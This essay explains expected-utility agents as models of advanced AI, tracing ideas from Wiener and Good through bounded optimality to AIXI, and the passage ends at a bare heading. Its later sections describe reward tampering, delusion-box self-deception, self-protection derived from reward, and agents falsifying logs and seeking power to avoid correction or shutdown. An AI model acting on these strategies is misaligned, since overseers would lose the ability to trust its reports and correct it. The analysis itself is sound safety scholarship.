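# Idealised decision-theoretic agents as models of advanced AI

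## What an idealised agent is and what it can be a model of

An idealised agent is an imaginary decision-maker that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, usually with unlimited time and computing power to work out which action that is. Philosophers and economists developed the idea as an account of rational choice in people. AI safety researchers adopted it to reason about machines more capable than any that existed. They could not examine such machines, so they asked what a perfect decision-maker would do in their place. Defenders credit this method with identifying real problems years before any system had them. Critics reply that it taught people to picture the danger as a powerful servant that carries out a badly stated order to the letter and cannot be stopped, as in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice. Both sides rely on the same small body of decision theory.

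### A single choice

An outcome is one way things may turn out, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an outcome is if the agent takes a given action. To get the expected utility of an action A, multiply the utility U of each possible outcome o by its probability and add up the results:

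EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

A program that routes cargo ships might have to choose between a narrow strait and a longer route. The strait offers a 0.9 chance of an early arrival (utility 10) and a 0.1 chance of running aground (utility −50), so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The longer route has a certain utility of 5. An idealised agent therefore takes the longer route, even though the strait would turn out better nine times in ten.

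The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If running aground had a utility of −30, it would still be the worst outcome by far, but the strait would be worth 6 and the agent would take it. So a utility function has to represent how much better one outcome is than another, and it isn't obvious where that information could come from. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, got it from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates their method with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer the person a lottery ticket that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. We raise the probability until the person is indifferent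 between the ticket and Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The formula does not restrict what the agent may want, so it can describe a saint or an agent that wants as many postage stamps as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the preferences need not be selfish, since a person can rank a gift to charity above a lavish dinner, or a child's survival above their own.

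### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 argument for why anyone's preferences should fit this formula uses four conditions, or axioms, on how an agent ranks lotteries (options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities).

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
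- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it rules a gamble out.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent gets either one only with probability p and gets the same third thing C otherwise. Whatever two gambles have in common drops out of the comparison.

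Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function's expected values rank the lotteries exactly as the agent does. Ten years later the statistician Leonard Savage removed the need for known probabilities. His agent ranks acts whose results depend on the unknown state of the world. He derived both a utility function and a single set of probabilities from a ranking that obeys his own, longer list of axioms. We can read these probabilities as the agent's degrees of belief. The idea is that an agent that would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine considers rain more likely.

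Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires the axioms. Many reject completeness, because a person may have no settled view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty. Continuity sounds wrong to people who think they would refuse any gamble that risked their life for $10, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Defenders of the axioms argue that somebody could exploit an agent that breaks them, but how far that argument reaches is also disputed.

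The best-known counterexample to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Suppose one of 100 tickets will be drawn at random. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 for certain or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. In the second, the options are $2,500 on 33 tickets or $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33-ticket gamble in the second. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × U($2,500), while the second requires it to be smaller.

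One can defend the theory by counting "nothing, when one could have taken $2,400" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". But a similar redescription could explain away any violation, so the claim that something is an expected-utility maximiser is empty until someone specifies what counts as an outcome.

### What the theorem leaves out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences, however the agent arrives at them. The agent might calculate expected utilities, follow habits that happen to give the same answers, or look up each answer in an enormous table.

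Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that an agent can be represented as having certain beliefs and desires without actually having them. One can represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that does not make it one. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes is a perfect expected-utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences between actions stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences have not changed, the representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe what he believes and wants.

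One can fairly reply that this is far-fetched, and that when someone's choices fit a utility function, the simplest explanation is that they really have such beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* leans towards this view. But this is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation may turn up, and the mathematics doesn't support the inference. If an AI system's behaviour fits a utility function, it remains open whether anything inside the system plays the role of that function.

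### From one choice to a policy

Most interesting behaviour takes more than one step, so an idealised agent needs a policy, which is a rule that specifies what it does in each situation it may meet. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, just as it does when choosing a single action.

Suppose the routing program in the strait example can order a survey that reveals for certain whether the ship would run aground, but the delay lowers utility by 1. Consider the policy "order the survey, take the strait if it is clear, otherwise go the long way round". With probability 0.9 the strait is clear and the utility is 10 − 1 = 9, and with probability 0.1 it is not and the utility is 5 − 1 = 4. The expected utility is therefore 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, which is higher than for the long way round (5) or the strait without a survey (4). The program orders the survey only because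 the information helps it choose a route, so the survey is an instrumental goal, while the safe and early arrival of the cargo is closer to a final goal. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind, that an expected-utility maximiser will always look at free evidence that may bear on its decision.

The calculation rests on an unstated assumption that the agent has the same utility function when it reads the survey as when it ordered it. Ulysses could not assume this about himself. He would most have liked to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home, but he foresaw that once he heard them he would want to stay, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. An idealised agent with a fixed utility function does not need to restrain itself in this way, because it can rely on itself to follow the plan later.

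AI research has its own version of this theory. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) traces to work on planning from the late 1950s. At each step, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward. The probabilities of the world's next state depend only on its current state and the agent's action. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns a policy for such a process by trial and feedback, aiming for a large total reward.

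### Reward and the state of the world

Naudé lists reward functions, loss functions and several other quantities as the AI equivalents of utility functions. Treating them as equivalent is harmless for a program that sorts photographs, but it hides an important difference when an agent can act on its surroundings.

Suppose the shipping company sends the routing program a reward after each voyage, equal to the utilities above and calculated from an electronic log. As long as the log is accurate, an agent that maximises reward and an agent whose utility depends on where the cargo is will both order the survey and expect 8.5. If the program can also write to the log, the reward maximiser will falsely record an early arrival, because that brings a certain reward of 10. The other agent gains nothing from a false entry, because a ship that never left harbour has the same utility whatever the log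 says. This agent can still be wrong about where the cargo is if somebody else falsifies the log.

Researchers call the false entry reward tampering. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) cite a 2022 mathematical argument that tampering, combined with self-preservation to keep the reward flowing, is the best strategy for maximising reward wherever it is feasible. The argument therefore applies only to agents that maximise reward and can feasibly tamper with it.

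That premise does not follow from developers having trained a system with rewards. During training, reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. The finished system may pursue the reward, the result the developers intended, or something else that coincided with both in training but no longer does in use. Bengio and colleagues discuss this last possibility as goal misgeneralisation.

### Four claims that one model can carry

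When a researcher argues that an advanced AI would do something because an expected-utility maximiser would, the argument may rest on any of four different claims. People on both sides shift between these claims, and an objection that refutes one can fail to affect another.

The model may be a forecast that developers will engineer advanced AI as an idealised agent, with a component that stores the utility function and a procedure that searches for the best-scoring action. Naudé quotes the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who wrote in 2015 that AI researchers aim to build "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading companies are working on generalist agents, systems that plan and pursue goals across almost all the tasks people can do. This is good evidence that companies are building agents,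 but much weaker evidence that those agents will contain a utility function. Training adjusts a neural network's connections to reduce a loss function, and the finished network need not contain that function or anything like it.

The claim may instead be about behaviour: advanced AI will act roughly as if it maximised expected utility, whatever its internal workings. The relevant mathematics is then the axioms, and the evidence is the system's choices. A system could fit this description without a utility function anywhere in its code, while one with an explicit utility function could fail to fit it because its search procedure is poor.

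A researcher may instead hold only that the idealised agent is a limiting case worth studying, one that real systems approach as they gain computing power. A model described by Naudé gives this an exact meaning. In it, a bounded agent (an agent with limited computing power) starts from a habitual mix of actions and can depart from it only within a budget B. The model measures the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Suppose that the routing program, with no survey on offer, picks the strait half the time out of habit. With B = 0 it keeps to its habit and averages 4.5. One bit of budget is just enough for it to take the long way round every time, which gives 5 and is what the idealised agent would do. The bounded agent in this small model therefore reaches the ideal as its budget grows, but finding out whether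 larger trained networks approach it in the same way would require studying those networks.

The remaining claim is that the agent is a worst case to design against. An engineer can make this claim without any opinion on what future AI will be like. The argument is that a safeguard that holds against a perfect maximiser with the wrong goal should also hold against a clumsier one. This is sound where the danger comes from competence, as when an agent searches for a way around a restriction. It is less convincing where the harm comes from confusion. A perfect maximiser never forgets an instruction halfway through a job or contradicts its own plan, so a safeguard that relies on consistent behaviour could work against it but fail against a real system.

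### How a false model informs and misleads

An idealised agent can serve as a model even though it does not exist. Physics students begin with bodies that fall without air resistance. The formula predicts that a stone dropped from 20 metres will land after 2.0 seconds, which is very nearly right. For a skydiver who jumps from 4,000 metres, it predicts a landing speed of 280 metres per second, when the true speed levels off at about 55. An engineer who designed a safety net for the higher speed would at least have a net that was strong enough, so a false model can be useful in planning for the worst case. But the same formula implies that a parachute is useless, because it omits air resistance, which a parachute needs to slow the fall and make the jump safe.

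Whether a conclusion about an idealised agent applies to real AI depends on which assumptions it needs. The claim that an agent will give up resources to get useful information assumes only modest competence, so it probably holds for most systems that plan at all. A proof that some kind of safeguard cannot work may assume unlimited computation, in which case it might not apply to real systems.

Economists have used the idealised agent for longer than anyone, with mixed results. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* describes how neoclassical economists use expected utility to explain, predict and prescribe choices, despite empirical and conceptual criticism. The theory can predict what people choose without modelling how they think, but it goes wrong in many everyday situations. Economists know roughly where it goes wrong because they can give people Allais's choices between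 lotteries and count their answers. For most of the period in which researchers applied the idealised agent to advanced AI, they had no advanced AI to test it on.

Naudé suspects that AI systems may resemble homo economicus more closely than people do. He concedes that machines have finite resources. More computing power would not supply everything the ideal requires, however. Savage's agent starts with a list of every possible state of the world and every possible outcome, and chooses among acts defined over that list, whereas a real decision-maker meets possibilities that were not on any list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a difficulty for every existing theory of how one ought to choose, and it is most serious for a system that acts in a world its designers did not foresee.

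## From Wiener's warning to the rational-agent textbook, 1950 to 1995

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned that learning machines would find strategies their programmers had not foreseen, and do so too quickly for anyone to intervene. He illustrated the warning with a checkers-playing program, an imaginary bottle factory and the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, rather than deriving it from expected utility.

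The story comes from Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"). An apprentice, left alone, uses his master's magic to make a broom fetch water for a bath. The broom fills the bath and every basin and keeps going, because the apprentice has forgotten the word that stops it. He splits it with a hatchet, and both halves get up and fetch water. The house is flooding when the sorcerer comes home and orders the brooms back into the corner.

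### Why speed defeats correction

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) disputed the common reassurance that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it, so its makers can always interrupt it and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program of the kind IBM had developed. The simplest game-playing programs score each legal move with fixed numerical weights for factors such as pieces won or lost and mobility, then play the highest-scoring move. A learning program also periodically reviews the record of past games to find which weights go best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy in the endgame because it kept to a strategy suited to the middle of the game.

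The programmer could in principle work out why the program made each move, but perhaps not until long after the machine has finished the job. An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense their position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can halt production whenever he likes, but he may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted it six months earlier.

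Wiener used the broom to make the same point about time. Even if the stop word was somewhere in the sorcerer's library, the apprentice might have drowned while looking for it. There was little wrong with the order itself, since he asked for water and got it. Wiener's example of a wish granted in a harmful way was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The sorcerer's-apprentice view that critics later objected to combines the two faults, a process that can't be stopped in time and a request that is granted harmfully.

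Wiener combined them too, in the passage that later writers quote most. If we use a machine that we cannot interfere with once it has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The condition matters because an owner who can notice a mistake and correct it in time loses only some bottles when the purpose is slightly wrong. Wiener's most serious example allowed no correction. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day control the push-button weapons of a nuclear war. They would have to learn from a war game, because enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for victory in that game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive.

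### What was still missing

The checkers example already contains much of the later model. The program changes its weights, but the standard for evaluating them is always winning. It is better at winning than its programmer, and a faster machine with a more important task would leave no time to intervene.

These game-playing programs use no probabilities, but they have something close to utilities, since even the simplest picks the option with the highest number. That number is based on features of the board that roughly indicate who is winning, whereas a utility function rates the outcomes themselves. Wiener knew von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and said that it did not describe real game-playing machines. It suits noughts and crosses, where a player can survey every possibility. Claude Shannon had described perfect play for chess in 1950, but recognised that no computer could carry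 it out.

Wiener also doubted that perfect play was the best way to beat an imperfect opponent. His example was Admiral Nelson, who won his battles by judging from the record how inexperienced the enemy fleets were. If Nelson had assumed that they would make the best possible moves, he would have faced a long and indecisive war that he might have lost. An expected-utility maximiser can be as bold as Nelson by assigning probabilities to its opponent's mistakes, so this is less of an objection to expected utility than it may seem. But Wiener was right to warn that preparing for a perfect adversary is a disadvantage when the real one is fallible.

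Self-protection is the largest gap. Neither the broom nor the bottle factory acts to keep itself running, though magic does revive the broom's two halves. Wiener came closest to the idea in writing about slavery. He argued that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that no slave can be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves had often dominated their Roman owners, and feared that machines would do the same as they improved. But he gave no reason why a machine built to make bottles would resist an owner who tried to stop it.

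### Good's two lines of work

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. He wrote about both decision theory and intelligent machines. In *Rational Decisions*, which he first gave as a lecture in September 1951, he related probability theory to the theory of rational behaviour and proposed a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately. Statisticians now call it the logarithmic scoring rule. In one version, a forecaster receives a fee of 1 + log₂ q, where q is the probability that he gave to whatever then happened. Suppose he thinks the chance of rain is 0.8. If he says so, his expected fee is

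0.8 × (1 + log₂ 0.8) + 0.2 × (1 + log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.28

If he exaggerates and says 0.95, his expected fee falls to about 0.08. So a forecaster who maximises his expected fee will report what he believes. The employer gets honest forecasts by choosing the right quantity to reward, provided the forecaster is a maximiser and can't influence the weather.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good predicted that once a machine could design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, which might lead to a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving human beings.

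In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first one would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

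Good was wrong about the date, and his argument for an intelligence explosion has a gap. His definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any person, but an explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next one much harder to find. His proviso about docility is also odd, because he relies on the machine for advice on how to control it, and its owners would already need to trust it to follow that advice safely.

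Although Good had worked on rational decisions, he centred this essay on the brain. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he tried to explain its behaviour by adapting Donald Hebb's theory that groups of neurons which fire together are the units of thought. He thought ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

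### AI as the study of rational agents

AI researchers at first took their idea of rationality from logic. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), trace this idea to a 1958 paper by John McCarthy, one of the field's founders. It holds that an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This rule is little help under uncertainty. If the cargo-routing program's goal is to arrive early, the strait gives it only a 0.9 chance of doing so and the long route gives it no chance, so neither action qualifies. Expected utility favours the long route, by 5 to 4, and also allows one goal to be traded against another. By the late 1980s several researchers were designing agents based on expected utility.

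In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* around the rational agent. They defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. An ideal rational agent always takes the action it can expect to do best on its performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designers built in. It need not think like a person, and its expectations can be wrong. The book became the most widely used AI textbook, so many students met the idealised agent in their first course on the subject.

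This definition is a standard for judging machines. Russell and Subramanian say explicitly that the utility function is external to the agent and defines the problem the designer has to solve.

The designer therefore also has to answer Wiener's question of whether the measure is the one we really want. In the 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig suggested that a plausible measure for a vacuum-cleaning agent would be the amount of dirt it cleaned up in an eight-hour shift. In the next edition, they pointed out that a rational agent could score highly by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

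### Satisficing

Forty years earlier, the economist Herbert Simon had argued against starting with the perfect agent. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace it with a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information that organisms can get and the "computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms, including man" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*).

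Simon's agent has an aspiration level, which is the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. It considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. It raises the level if satisfactory options are easy to find and lowers it if they are hard to find. In 1956 Simon called this satisficing. The broader term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper.

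Simon's example was someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One might object that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often arrive one after another, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that each offer is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and that waiting for an offer costs $200. A seller who takes the first offer of at least $15,000 will need two offers on average and clear $17,100 after costs. One who holds out for $19,900 will need a hundred on average and spend $20,000 on waiting, about as much as the sale brings in. The best minimum is $18,000, which clears $18,000 on average. But a seller can calculate that only by knowing the range of offers and the cost of waiting. The perfect agent of economic theory needs to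 know far more, and Simon's point was that people usually choose without even this much knowledge.

A satisficing bottle factory that stopped once it had covered the month's orders would not have ruined its owner. Satisficing therefore gives some protection against excess, but the first satisfactory plan the agent finds could still be a drastic one.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian thought Simon's work described real decision-makers well but gave no general account of how to build a good one. They kept the utility function and changed what the designer maximises over. Let V be the expected utility of a way of behaving, averaged over the environments the agent may face. A perfectly rational agent has the best agent function, which is their name for a policy based on the history of perceptions:

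f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over all agent functions f

A bounded-optimal agent has the best program that its own machine M can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l for M

Here "argmax" means the option that gives the largest value, and **E** is the set of environments. The first definition does not include a machine, and no real machine can satisfy it for any non-trivial task, because the environment changes while the program is calculating. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will choose the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. The second definition always has a solution in the chess case, because a computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected result under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet identify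 such a program.

In 1971 Good proposed type II rationality, which maximises expected utility after a deduction for the time and effort of deliberating. A program that follows this rule has to decide how long to think, but choosing the best line of thought is itself a calculation, often harder than the original problem, and deciding how to do that calculation requires another. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by judging whole programs, including the time they spend deciding what to think about.

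Their main illustration is a machine that reads addresses and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In a small example, three decision rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The best rule finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so its expected quality when run alone is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle rule finishes half the time, so its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the deadline always fell at 10 seconds, the best rule would be the right choice. An agent that needed no time to think would have no reason to prefer the middle rule, so studying that agent would not help an engineer decide which rule to install.

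An agent's limits can change what kind of behaviour is right, as well as how good that behaviour is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If perfectly rational players repeat the game for a known number of rounds, they will defect in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's result that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Treating the perfect agent as an approximation to these players would lead one to predict defection, although they can sustain cooperation.

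Russell and Subramanian proved their results for simple machines that handle one short task after another, which are far from general agents. They suggested that bounded optimality could define the whole field of AI, but added that this claim "may, or may not, stand the test of time". Their proposal does not address Wiener's condition, because a bounded-optimal program for running the bottle factory would still pursue maximum productivity as well as its hardware allowed.

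## AIXI and the first exact models of a misaligned agent, from 2000

Wiener and Good warned about machines that neither of them could specify. In 2000 Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gave a complete formula for an agent that learns to maximise reward in a world it initially knows nothing about. Hutter later named the agent AIXI. No computer can run the formula, but researchers could work out on paper what such an agent would do. By 2011 some of them were arguing that it would be misaligned, meaning that it would not pursue what its designers intended, because it would feed itself false rewards if given the chance.

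### Learning by eliminating programs

To apply the expected-utility formula, an agent needs a utility function and the probability of each outcome. Hutter observed that before designers build a system, they rarely know the right utility function or the environment the system will work in. In his model, the environment supplies the utilities as a stream of rewards. The probabilities come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

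In each cycle the agent acts, for example by moving a limb, and the environment then returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess player might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

Each hypothesis about the environment is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, but the agent discards a program only when its output contradicts something that has happened. Solomonoff proved that predictions made this way converge on the true probabilities if those probabilities are computable.

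Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For its last action, the agent must choose between left and right. Going left gives a reward of 1 if the short program is true, going right gives a reward of 5 if the long program is true, and either gives nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for left and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for right, so the agent goes right, although it will probably get nothing.

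When the agent has more than one action remaining, it also has to consider what it will learn. Suppose that left instead gives a reward of 1 under either program, and right gives 4 under the long program only. With one action remaining, the agent goes left, because the expected reward is 1 for left and 0.8 for right. With two, going left twice gives 2. If the agent tries right first, there is a 0.2 chance that it gets 4 and then goes right again for another 4, and a 0.8 chance that it gets nothing and then goes left for 1. The expected total is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, so the agent experiments, for the same reason that the routing program ordered a survey of the strait.

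### The formula

The simplest version of AIXI, as given by Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extends this calculation to every program and to the whole of the agent's life:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q)

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over.

- aₖ is the action in the current cycle k. "Arg max" picks the action that gives the largest value for everything to its right.
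- oₖ and rₖ are the observation and reward that follow. The sum covers every combination that might come back.
- m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The dots stand for the same alternation of maxima and sums in the cycles between k and m.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. (In earlier formulas U was a utility function.) U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the series of observations and rewards that q outputs in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ.

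The last sum adds the weights of all programs that reproduce both what has already happened and one particular future. AIXI multiplies that total by the reward in that future and does the same for every other future. The maxima alternate with the sums because AIXI sees each result before choosing again. AIXI doesn't need to turn the weights into probabilities, since dividing them all by the same number doesn't change which action is best. In the original two-program example, right scores higher than left, 5/32 to 4/32.

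Once somebody has chosen the machine U, the lifetime m and the finite lists of possible actions and perceptions, nothing else is open.

### What one could now ask

Hutter contrasted AIXI with the general idea of a rational agent, which does not specify the agent's beliefs. AIXI is completely defined, so there is a definite answer to whether a claim about its behaviour follows from the formula, even if that answer is hard to find. He imagined a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO with an AIXI brain, rewarded partly by teachers and partly according to its battery level and the condition of its body. The robot would need teachers at first because it would know nothing about the world and would otherwise run out of battery.

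He then listed questions about this robot, often with a guess at the answer. He thought it would listen to its teachers and would probably improve itself. He also raised the possibility that it would manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more reward. He guessed "likely no" on whether it would hack its own reward system, as people do with drugs, because it would die and so collect little reward in the long run. He thought some of these questions needed rigorous investigation before anyone released such a robot, and admitted that many were still unexplored.

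Hutter's guess about drugs relies on the fact that they damage the people who take them, which isn't in the formula. A false reward need not damage a machine. He referred readers to two researchers who had reached a different conclusion.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places an imaginary device between the agent and the rest of its environment. In each cycle the agent can send this "delusion box" a small program, which changes the agent's observations before they arrive. At first the box passes everything through unaltered. Ring and Orseau asked whether four agents would use the box. All four choose actions as AIXI does, but they differ in their utility functions and in how they discount the future.

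| Agent | What has utility for it | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a set goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to show itself something predictable |
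| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently, because it learns little from its own inventions |

According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not train it to do what they wanted.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives rewards between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Trying to use the box is worth at least P × 1. Honest work is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where the second term assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is about 71% if the average reward from honest work is 0.6, and about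 91% if it is 0.9.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less certainty. Its utility halves with every cycle of delay, so if the box can display success in 2 cycles and real success takes 10, a 1 in 256 chance that the box works is enough.

Ring and Orseau called these results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of the arguments are full proofs. They assumed that the agent had explored its environment enough to be as sure of the box as the calculation required, that the box was free to use, and that nobody could take it away.

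### Why a reward maximiser would protect itself

A companion paper, Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), studies agents that can rewrite their own code. Such an agent is mortal in the sense that it may turn itself into something that no longer optimises its utility function. Ring and Orseau then combined mortality with the delusion box and let the environment rewrite the agent's code too.

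In their simplest case, the agent's code can only be that of the reinforcement-learning agent itself or of a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show a reward of 0. The optimal agent uses the box to get a reward of 1 in every cycle while its code is intact, but gets 0 if it becomes the simpleton. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code has survived, so it behaves the same as an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau thus derived self-protection from reward, without giving the agent a separate goal of surviving, whereas Wiener had given no reason why a machine built for some other job would protect itself.

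The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still see threats. A prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it observes with something predictable, so it can no longer see danger. A goal-seeking agent has a similar problem. Ring and Orseau thought that it might try to make itself safe before using the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might also pursue its goal without using the box.

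They concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI, since it behaves as its designers intended. It tries to protect its code, but survival alone is not enough for it because it values new information. However, an agent that behaves as designed can still be dangerous, and a knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to leave a city standing if it could learn more by taking it apart.

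### Intervening in the supply of reward

The delusion box makes tampering easy, but a real agent might have to outwit or overpower the people who control its reward. Hutter returned to this problem with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter cite that paper for the claim that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it.

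Such a strong conclusion needs several premises, which the routing program can illustrate. In every voyage so far, its reward has matched both the cargo's actual location and the location recorded in the electronic log, because the two have always agreed. The program's experience therefore fits two hypotheses about which of them determines its reward. It could test them by making one false entry in the log, and it will do so if it values information as AIXI does and the false entry would lose it little reward. If the reward turns out to depend on the log, the program can expect more reward from controlling the log than from moving cargo, and still more if nobody can correct the log or switch the program off.

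Someone could dispute any step of this argument. The program might start with such a strong bias towards the cargo hypothesis that the test never looks worthwhile. Its designers might give it too few actions to reach the log, although they would have to think of every route. A program that maximises only the reward from the current voyage has little to gain from a long effort to gain power. The owners could also penalise the first false entry they discover, but that would teach the program that tampering is unprofitable when they notice it. The argument also applies only to reward maximisers, and experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems are among them.

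### Utility functions about the world

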